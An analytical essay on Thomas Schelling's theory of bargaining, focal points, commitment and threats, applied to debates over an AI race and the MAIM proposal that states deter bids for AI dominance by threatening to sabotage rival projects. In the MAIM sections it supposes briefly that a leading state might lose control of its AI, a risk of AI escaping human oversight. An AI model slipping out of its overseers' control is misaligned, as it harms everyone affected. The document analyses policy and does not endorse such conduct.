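# Schelling's theory of bargaining and commitment in arguments about AI coordination

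## Schelling's ideas about bargaining, threats and commitment

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who studied bargaining between parties that can badly hurt each other and would both rather avoid it. His main works on the subject, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), supplied much of the vocabulary of Cold War nuclear strategy. He shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics, largely for this work. People who worry about a race between companies or states to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up his ideas, but they draw very different advice from them. Some want states to deter one another with threats, while others want rivals to slow down together.

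In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had his central idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe, and spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. He moved to Yale in 1953 and wrote the idea up as *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He then wrote a second article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), and made both into chapters of the 1960 book. In the late 1950s he also worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military.

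The strategic problem of those years was largely whether others would believe American promises and threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarked that nobody seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. The United States had promised to fight for its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but the Soviet Union could strike back, so keeping the promise might ruin the United States. Such a threat deters only an opponent who believes it, and repeating it more forcefully does not make it more believable.

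### Rivals who also share an interest

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the 1950s it was most successful at analyzing zero-sum games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Schelling thought almost no international conflict was zero-sum except a war of extermination. For example, two nuclear powers may disagree about everything else but both prefer almost any settlement to a nuclear war.

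Schelling distinguished games of pure conflict, pure coordination and mixed motives with an example about Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty. They are on separate trains and cannot communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they choose different stations and Moriarty wins it when they choose the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they choose the same station, it is pure coordination. If both win only by choosing the same station, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another, they share an interest in coordinating but disagree about where. Schelling called this a mixed-motive game, and he counted wars, strikes, price wars and most negotiations as examples.

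In a mixed-motive game, the two sides' common interests cannot be separated from their conflict, because each side uses the shared fear of disaster to get its way. This sounds obvious once stated, but in the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled that it had been new to John Strachey, a former British defence minister and Marxist economist. Strachey had praised the book warmly, though no particular chapter had impressed him. He had always known that enemies can have common interests, but had supposed that one could separate those interests from the conflict and deal with each in turn.

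### Focal points

People can have trouble coordinating even when their interests are entirely shared. If a husband and wife lose each other in a department store and have not arranged a meeting place, it does not help him to ask himself where she would like to go. She will go where she thinks he will look, and he will look where he thinks she expects him to, so each guess depends on another guess without end. Couples do find each other, though, because some place strikes both as obvious and each trusts the other to see that it is. Such a place is a focal point, an outcome that people who cannot or do not fully communicate converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious.

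Schelling tried this out by giving small puzzles to people he knew. In the best known, they had to say where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In the other puzzles, too, respondents succeeded only if their answers matched.

| Task | What people chose |
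|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of six numbers, of which the first three are 7, 100 and 13 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 split it evenly |
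| Find each other on a map after parachuting in | 7 of 8 went to the bridge |

With 36 heads and 6 tails, two respondents drawn at random would match about three times in four, compared with half the time for two people flipping coins. The result for positive numbers is more striking because there are infinitely many to choose from. People tend to say 3, 7, 13 or 100 when asked simply to pick a number, but switch to 1 when asked to pick the number that others will pick. They have many "favourite" numbers to choose among, but only one smallest number. A focal point therefore has to be unique as well as prominent, and the most popular option may not be unique.

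In a second set of puzzles, the players' interests partly clashed. Players A and B again name heads or tails and get nothing unless they match, but two heads pay A $3 and B $2, and two tails pay the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's. If these answers are paired at random, A earns about $1.66 on average and B about $1.25. Flipping coins would have earned each of them $1.25, so the shared tendency to choose heads increased the pair's total earnings, but all of the gain went to A. B still did better by choosing heads, which earned about $1.45 on average against those A's, compared with about 82 cents for tails. A focal point can therefore hold even when it is unfair to one side, because that side would do worse by switching alone.

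Schelling himself called the sample behind these results unscientific. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes the New York question as part of an informal survey of his students. Many of the respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains run into Grand Central. This shared background does little to weaken the claim that people can coordinate without talking, but it is a reason for caution about applying the results to rivals who have less in common. Schelling made the same reservation, noting that what is prominent depends on the time, the place and who the people are. For example, only people who know mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular field.

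In an interview with Region Focus (2005), Schelling explained that the puzzles also bear on open negotiation, where people still need something to bring them to a common expectation of the outcome. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each accept any price within some range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this of the other. Then at every price in the range, at least one of them could be pushed further, and the other knows it, so argument alone gives them no reason to stop at one price rather than another. They often stop at an even split, a round number or last year's terms. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will assume he will keep conceding.

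### Tacit bargaining and limits in war

Tacit bargaining means reaching an understanding through actions and expectations instead of an explicit agreement. Governments at war, or close to it, often can bargain only this way. They may not be talking to each other, they may distrust any signed agreement, and each may fear that an offer to talk will look like weakness.

In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players commanded opposing armies on a map. Each wanted as much ground as possible without a fight, and had to order troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies would clash. Fourteen of 22 players on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew their line exactly along the map's only river. When Schelling paired off players who had ignored the river, 55 of the 56 pairings ended in a clash. Players could in principle have coordinated on a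 road instead, but the map had several.

Schelling found the same pattern in real wars. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other in battle, largely without any agreement made for that war. They could have followed other rules, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer to one side or the other. But each raises questions about how much, where and by whom. Each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, knowing that a wrong guess could end all restraint. Using no gas at all avoided this guessing. In the Korean War, the fighting stayed on the peninsula, with a river as the main northern boundary, and the United States used no atomic weapons. Any limit on the size of the bombs or the choice of targets would have been much harder to convey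 than a rule against using any. When the United States helped France in Indochina, it sent equipment but no troops, since a government that sends a few soldiers has no easy way to show that it will not send more.

Such rules settle on differences of kind, where everyone can see whether a party has crossed the line, and erode when they are a matter of degree. The history fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Armies also stop at rivers because rivers are hard to cross, and fear of retaliation in kind may be enough to explain why Germany and the Western Allies held back from using gas. Japan did use it in China, against an opponent that could not reply in kind. The map puzzle is useful here because its river had no military value, and most players settled on it simply because it was conspicuous.

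Schelling claimed less for the argument than some later readers have. He wrote that it shows where to look for a limit, not how likely rivals are to find one. He also observed that a proposal can work even if nobody accepts it. If one parachutist idly said, before the engine failed, that he would head for the highest hill, both will go there, even if one of them hates climbing. But a party may also avoid the subject on purpose. If one parachutist will fly more carefully while unsure of a rescue, the other benefits from leaving the meeting place undiscussed. Similarly, a government may refuse to discuss limits on war because the prospect of unlimited war keeps its opponent cautious.

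### Commitment and the game of Chicken

A focal point settles a bargain when neither side can change the situation, but often one side can, by making it too costly for itself to give way. Schelling gave the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and will hold out for more. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

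A commitment, in this sense, is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options to convince others that one will act in a certain way. In the game of Chicken, for example, Ann and Ben drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ann drives on | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

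If Ann were sure that Ben would swerve, she would drive on and get 4 instead of 3. If she were sure that he would drive on, she would swerve and get 2 instead of 0. If she is unsure, let *p* be her estimate of the chance that he drives on. Her average payoff is then 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*, if she swerves, and 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*, if she drives on, so she does better by driving on when *p* is below one third. The same calculation applies to Ben, so each driver's best choice depends on what they believe the other will do, and the payoffs in the table don't determine those beliefs.

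If Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben watches, she can no longer swerve. Ben now gets 2 if he swerves and 0 if he drives on, so if he is sensible he swerves, and Ann gets 4. Giving up one of her two options has made her better off. Ben has to see her do it, however, because otherwise he may drive on in the hope that she will swerve.

Ben can also throw out his wheel, and if both drivers do so at the same moment, both get 0. Schelling described a similar danger when people bargain by letter and a commitment binds as soon as the writer signs it. Two letters can cross in the post and leave both parties committed to incompatible positions. Assume that Ann and Ben would both swerve if neither had committed, and let *q* be the chance that Ben has already thrown his wheel away without Ann having noticed yet. Committing now brings Ann 4(1 − *q*). Waiting brings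 her 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, because she can still swerve if Ben turns out to have committed. Committing is therefore better only if *q* is below one third. If Ann expects Ben to be quick, she should hold back if she thinks he has probably committed already, but she has good reason to hurry if she thinks he is only about to.

### Devices for making a commitment

Throwing away a steering wheel is hard to imitate in practice. Schelling noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that who can do it, and how convincingly, depends mostly on institutions. Even the house buyer's bet can fail, because the seller can find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel it. Much of Schelling's writing catalogues devices that might be more binding.

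The oldest way to make a commitment is to destroy one's own line of retreat. An army that has done so will fight if attacked, and the enemy knows it. Schelling cited Xenophon, who drew up his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine, and Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved many of his best troops onto Quemoy, a small island that would have been hard to leave under fire. Chiang's move also constrained the United States, which could not easily let its ally lose those troops.

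Another way to make a commitment is to hand the decision to an agent who has no power or no wish to give in. A company's board can authorise its buyer to pay up to $16,000 and then not meet again for months. An American negotiator can point to a law that only Congress could change. An insurance company is a more frightening opponent in court than the driver it insures, because it has to think of all its future cases. During the Cold War some people proposed giving German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, on the theory that Soviet leaders would expect them to hesitate less than Americans would. The drawback is that the principal may also be unable to call back an agent whom the other side cannot persuade.

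Governments most often commit themselves by staking their reputation. A union leader who expects an offer of $1.60 an hour may publicly tell the members that any competent negotiator would get $2, and so make it impossible to accept less. This works only if both the demand and the result are public, because otherwise the leader's reputation isn't at risk. The United States made a ceremony of its obligation to defend Taiwan with the Formosa Resolution of 1955 and the accompanying treaty, and in Schelling's reading the ceremony increased the obligation as well as announcing it. A government that backs down in one place will also find it harder to convince anyone elsewhere. But a country that stakes its reputation on every small territory will soon have little of it left.

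A tripwire is a small force placed where an attacker would have to run over it. About 7,000 American soldiers were stationed in West Berlin, surrounded by Soviet and East German forces that they could not have held off. Schelling wrote that they could, however, die in a way that guaranteed that "the action cannot stop there". The sector had exact borders, so no one could dispute whether an attacker had crossed them. The commitment to Berlin as a whole was much vaguer. When the Wall went up in 1961, the Western governments could choose between a strict and a lenient reading of their duty, and they chose the lenient one.

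These cases illustrate Schelling's theory but do not test it. The Soviet Union never attacked West Berlin, but nobody can know whether it would have done so without the garrison there. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate commitment from an intuitive or accidental one. The examples do support the logic of the steering wheel, that a commitment weakens if the other side cannot see it or can see a way out of it.

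### Threats and promises, deterrence and compellence

Ann could also bind herself to copy whatever Ben does. This is a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other party does, and it requires Ben to show his choice first. Ben gets 0 if they both drive on and 3 if they both swerve, so he swerves, and Ann then swerves too and also gets 3.

Her commitment contains a threat and a promise. She threatens to drive on if Ben does, although she would then get 0 instead of the 2 she would get by swerving. She promises to swerve if he does, although driving on would get her 4 instead of 3. Ben needs a reason to believe her because in each case she commits to something she will not want to do when the time comes. Schelling used the word "threat" only for this situation. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway,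 but he is making a threat if he says he will shoot.

A successful promise has to be kept, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out. Promises are also hard to make binding. Schelling gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his victim. The victim would swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. Corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend them money without it. Where no court will enforce a promise, the parties can sometimes divide it into small steps. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat, but if they take turns giving small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. The parties also have to tie the promise to something they can observe, even when that is not quite the thing they care about.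 For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

Schelling also distinguished threats by their purpose. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from acting. Compellence, a word he coined, is a threat meant to make someone act or stop. If I park my car across your path, I deter you from driving on, because I can stay there indefinitely and the decision to collide is yours. To make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop, but early enough for me to get away. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep delaying. It also has to make clear how much is enough. "Go back", for example, leaves open how far, a problem that "stop where you are" avoids. For these reasons, Schelling thought compellence was generally harder than deterrence.

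Both deterrent and compellent threats fail without an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes he won't be shot if he stops. Assurances are easier to believe with deterrence, because each day that the threatened person complies and goes unharmed is evidence that they hold. Someone who gives in to a compellent threat has to trust that another demand won't follow.

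Schelling proposed the threat that leaves something to chance for cases where the threatened act is too terrible for anyone to carry out on purpose. One side threatens to raise the risk of a shared disaster rather than to cause it deliberately. Schelling (1958), in the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how each side's fear that the other will strike first can give the other more reason to do so. An opponent can use salami tactics against a commitment with vague limits, advancing in steps too small to provoke the response that the whole advance would, as when a child who has been told to stay out of the water begins by wetting its feet.

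### The decisions about AI

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, though writers set the threshold in different places. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, presents conflict among AI developers and nations as a problem for game theory, and Schelling's *Arms and Influence* is the first item in its list of further reading. People apply Schelling's ideas mainly to three decisions. The first is whether to draw red lines, which are stated limits on AI that everyone is meant to refuse to cross, or to respond to if someone else crosses them. The second is whether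 companies and states should pause or slow the development of more capable systems, and whether any of them can risk doing so if its rivals might not. The third is whether states should deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, and with what threat.

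## The case for deterring AI dominance by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how states should handle a race to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt and Wang had run technology companies. Their central proposal was Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to achieve it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

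Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had already called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, enforced if necessary by bombing data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. MAIM in its simplest form does not need a treaty, because any state able to sabotage a rival's project can make the threat on its own.

### Why a rival might not sit still

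In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument for MAIM and answered its critics. They argued that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could copy them, perhaps including missile defences good enough to stop nuclear retaliation. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The state might promise to use its AI only for peaceful purposes, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards. Such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia, for instance. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished.

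The argument relies heavily on what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and so produce better AI researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In April 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. They also argued that China could probably steal American models and that nuclear powers could protect their weapons against AI-enabled attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. It is uncertain whether this would happen, but the possibility could be enough to alarm a rival government. That government may also fear that the leading state will lose control of its AI, a fear that even the leading state's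 allies would share.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A company could protect itself better, but doing so would slow it down.

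### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

A state that wanted to stop a rival's project would have several options short of war. It could begin with espionage, then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, and then openly attack its computers. If that failed, it could strike the data centres with missiles or drones, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, April 2025), David Abecassis gave two reasons for escalating one step at a time: the rival gets chances to back down, and the attacker finds out whether the milder methods work.

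The proponents of MAIM think states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, so most of their advice is about making this less dangerous. They want governments to explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They recommend building data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and they advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that it alarms rivals. Inspections and checks on where chips are would help states tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states can move to one they can verify more fully.

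Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented MAIM as describing the position the leading AI powers were already in. They were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper was unclear about whether it was predicting this behaviour or recommending it. A defender commented under their article that it did both. The defender argued that states already have the means to cripple a rival's project and would have a motive if the gap grew, and that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes. The cautious version fits the evidence better. A state can have the means and motive to make a threat without making one, and Abecassis pointed out that, apart from export controls, states were not yet visibly using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

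### How a small risk can be enough

Threats high on the escalation ladder are hard to make credible. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could lead to nuclear war, and few people would believe a government that threatened to start one on purpose. A state could instead make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, and only raise the risk of such a war.

Suppose that the rival would lose 10 by yielding and 1,000 in a disaster. If refusing to yield carries a chance *r* of disaster, its expected loss from refusing is 1,000*r*, so yielding is the better choice once *r* is above 1 per cent. A threat to create such a small risk is also easier to believe than a threat of certain disaster, because a government that would never choose mutual ruin might well accept a small chance of it.

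Schelling derived the general rule in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The rival gets 0 by complying, 1 by defying the threat and escaping punishment, and −*X* if the disaster happens. If defiance carries a risk *r* of disaster, its average payoff is (1 − *r*) − *rX*, which is below 0 when *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). In the example, defiance without punishment is 10 better than yielding and disaster is 990 worse, so *X* is 99 and the risk must be greater than 1 in 100 for the threat to work.

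The threatener also has a reason to keep the risk small, because threats sometimes fail. The rival may misunderstand the threat, be unable to stop, or care less about disaster than the threatener thought. Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the rival yields, gets nothing if the rival carries on unpunished, and loses 1,000 in a disaster. If one threat in ten fails whatever its size, threatening certain disaster brings an average of 9 − 100, or −91, while threatening a 1 per cent risk brings 9 − 1, or 8. Any risk between 1 and 9 per cent is worth threatening. But if half of all threats fail, the upper limit falls to 1 per cent, the same as the lower limit, and no threat is worth making.

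Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modelled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as brinkmanship and likewise explained that, because errors are possible, a threatener must use the smallest threat that will work. Even that threat may carry a large risk, and their figures suggest that the crisis came very close to disaster.

Schelling gave the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun on him. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He has to run the risk himself for a while, since the hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car is going dangerously fast. The tactic works only because some speeds are dangerous but not certain to be fatal. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and sure to crash at sixty, the driver would have no threat he could bear to carry out.

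The escalation ladder provides such intermediate levels of risk. A cyberattack on a training run carries some risk of war, an attack that damages a power supply carries more, and a missile strike carries more still. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence because it would slow both sides down, but warns that the situation would become dangerously unstable if better security made covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, because states could then threaten each other's projects only with missiles. A government would be close to the position of the driver whose car is either safe or certain to crash.

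### Whether losing the project is a punishment

But ordinary sabotage is not a disaster for the state that suffers it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in an early commentary on MAIM that a state loses essentially the same thing whether it halts its AI project or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Schelling's formula gives the same result. If a sabotaged state ends up no worse off than one that complied, *X* is 0 and the required risk is 1/(1 + 0), or 100 per cent. If it also loses the 2 it spent on the project, and success would have brought it 10, *X* is 0.2 and sabotage still has to succeed more than 83 per cent of the time to deter it.

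Abecassis distinguished deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds costs beyond that failure. He doubted that sabotage could deny a determined state its AI. Developers watch their models closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He acknowledged that this was a small sample, and players may not behave like governments. But the defence of MAIM does not show that sabotage would be much more reliable than it was in these games.

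If sabotage cannot reliably stop a project, MAIM has to deter mainly through the danger of escalation. A 1 per cent risk of escalation could be enough, but the saboteur has to accept that risk too. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja used much the same American threat to argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The lack of an attack is weak evidence that the threat prevented one. If the threat does protect the grid, it should also partly protect American data centres from the cyberattacks on which MAIM relies.

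In reply to the RAND critique, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It would learn which methods, such as an intelligence recursion, were most likely to provoke an attack, and might choose safer ones. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubted that any state facing such a response would race regardless of the consequences.

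This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but gaining time is a more modest aim than preventing anyone from building superintelligence. The risk of disaster also accumulates with each round of sabotage. If the risk is 1 per cent per round, it reaches nearly 10 per cent over ten rounds, so the delay is worth having only if states use it to reach a safer arrangement.

### Deterrence or compellence

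MAIM is deterrence when it aims to prevent something a rival has not yet done. A government that threatens to attack if another state begins an intelligence recursion can wait, and the other state complies by not starting one. The same threat becomes compellence if the recursion is already running, because the rival then has to stop it. Demanding that a rival open its data centres to inspectors is compellence whether or not a recursion has begun. Hendrycks and Khoja want some compellence, since they expect that threats could push reluctant states into agreements on transparency. A strike that destroys a project outright is neither deterrence nor compellence, because it leaves the rival nothing to decide about that project, although it may serve as a warning about the next one.

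Schelling's reasons for thinking compellence harder than deterrence apply here. A state that demands a halt has to say by when, and how much of the rival's AI research has to stop. It also has to convince the rival that complying will end the attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM would work even if victims could not tell who had sabotaged them, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project regardless of who is responsible. That may be true of deterrence by denial, but a state that does not know who is attacking it cannot negotiate with the attacker or rely on its assurance that the attacks will end.

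Views about what is normal also affect the bargaining. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Wildeford and Delaney observed that the world regards training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. If governments came to regard a recursion as an attack, threatening to stop one would be a defence of the status quo. For now, the saboteur would have the harder task because sabotage would disturb the status quo.

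Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison shows that states do sabotage technology they fear. It is less useful for predicting how a rival would respond, because China and Russia have nuclear weapons with which to deter the United States, and Iran had none.

### Whether states can see what to sabotage

A threat of this kind also requires the threatener to know when the rival has crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will often get this wrong. They can count chips and watch data centres, but an improvement in algorithms may matter just as much and leave little trace. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model developed at much lower cost than those of its American competitors.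 Progress may come in bursts too short for spies to follow, and it may be spread across many laboratories and sites. The spying itself could provoke a confrontation, since an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the means of building it.

Arnold described two mistakes American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model altogether and let China win. A government that fears the second mistake will be more willing to risk the first, and this willingness gives its rival a reason to attack early too.

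False alarms weaken a threat because they also endanger those who comply. In Schelling's example, a watchdog that may bite trespassers may also bite people who stay off the property. If a state that holds back still faces half the risk of disaster that a defiant state faces, the smallest risk that deters defiance rises from 1 per cent in the earlier example to about 2 per cent. Both sides then face a risk of about 1 per cent even when everyone complies. If the two risks are equal, holding back makes the rival no safer, so the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

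Hendrycks and Khoja argued in reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that clear communication and inspections would reduce the danger. They also said that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Arnold was worried about a jump that takes days or less. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so the projections cannot establish how long one would take.

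Their first reply is fair in that a government without any doctrine might also attack on bad information, but it does not show that states would get the inspections. Abecassis pointed out that the original paper proposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, but a state cannot make that threat precisely while it still needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified. He thought the state might have to threaten other assets, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, which would look much more like blackmail. Two states could also agree to inspections because both dislike the uncertainty, but the agreement would then depend on a shared interest as much as on the threat. Abecassis preferred earlier limits that are easier to monitor, on making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place, and accepted that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

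### Whether the prize is too large

Some critics argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has no stable equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither state could improve on by changing only its own. In their view, each state would do better by racing than by holding back, because the first to build superintelligence might win an almost unlimited prize, while sabotage would only delay or damage its project. Some versions of this argument treat the prize as infinitely valuable. That assumption is too strong, because it implies that mutual assured destruction (MAD) could not deter a state either. A state that placed infinite value on winning would accept near-certain nuclear war for any chance of it.

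If the value of AI dominance is finite, whether a bid for it is worth making depends on the chance of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a nuclear first strike that can also be applied to such a bid. Let *V* be the value of winning, *s* the chance that the bid succeeds, *D* the loss if it fails, and *I* the loss from making the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The bid is worth making only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. If *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the chance of success is 50%, *V* must be greater than 120. If sabotage cuts that chance to 10%, *V* must be greater than 1,000.

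The same paper reaches a bleak conclusion about AI because, in its model, nobody could retaliate against the winner of a race to AGI, who would dominate every rival. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, an attacker expects retaliation, which makes a successful first strike very unlikely. Supporters of MAIM can accept the paper's conclusion, since they want states to act before the race is over. Sabotage would lower the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds, and the danger of escalation would make failure worse. But if sabotage only slows a project, the chance of success may stay high enough for a very large prize to justify the attempt.

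Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that escalation between rational states would be unavoidable without cooperative measures. This is consistent with their recommendations, but it fits poorly with the suggestion that MAIM already keeps the peace, because it implies that governments would still have to build the equilibrium.

### Whether racing is itself brinkmanship

A state that rushes to build powerful AI without adequate safety work may endanger everyone, including itself. One could therefore see the race as a game of Chicken, in which the worst outcome is that both sides carry on. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats brinkmanship as Chicken but classifies capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In one scenario, a defence minister's worst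 outcome is to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival secretly builds them.

The size of the shared risk determines which game the states are playing. Suppose losing the race does a state 10 units of harm and an AI catastrophe does it 1,000. If both states race, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected harm is about 5 plus 1,000 times the risk of catastrophe. If it yields, it suffers a certain 10. It should therefore yield once the risk is above about 0.5%, provided that yielding removes the risk. If the winner would carry on just as recklessly, yielding doesn't make the state safer, and it may as well keep racing.

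In the hitchhiker example, the driver can slow down as soon as the gun is out of the window. An AI developer whose rival has dropped out might use the extra time for safety work, but it might also want to finish before anyone else catches up, and it could not take back a dangerous model that someone had already stolen or released. The two people in the car can also both see how fast they are going. Nobody has a comparable gauge of the danger from AI, and informed people disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

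Brinkmanship also works only against a side that fears the danger. If one government thinks its AI is safe and the other thinks both may lose control, the worried government has more reason to yield, and the one that takes the danger less seriously wins the race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the trailing side suffers the full harm if the leading side fails to control its AI, but this affects the trailing side's choices only if that side believes it.

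Racing with unsafe AI creates a shared risk, but that risk lacks most of the features that would make it useful in bargaining. Most racers are trying to win and do not want their rivals to think them reckless. Racing would come closer to Schelling's brinkmanship if a government offered to stop cutting corners on safety once its rival accepted limits. Sabotage under MAIM fits his theory better because it is a deliberate step that a government can repeat, intensify or stop, though the government may be unable to stop the escalation that follows.

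### Alternatives proposed in 2026

The disagreement continued into 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) refers readers to the original proposal and to several of its critics. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed to deter conflict over AI by making the systems on which AI depends more resilient. Mueller was one of the RAND authors who had criticised MAIM the year before. Like MAIM's proponents, he and Frelinger drew on the Cold War, but they gave the opposite advice. Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to bid for dominance, whereas a resilient project gives a rival less reason to attack it.

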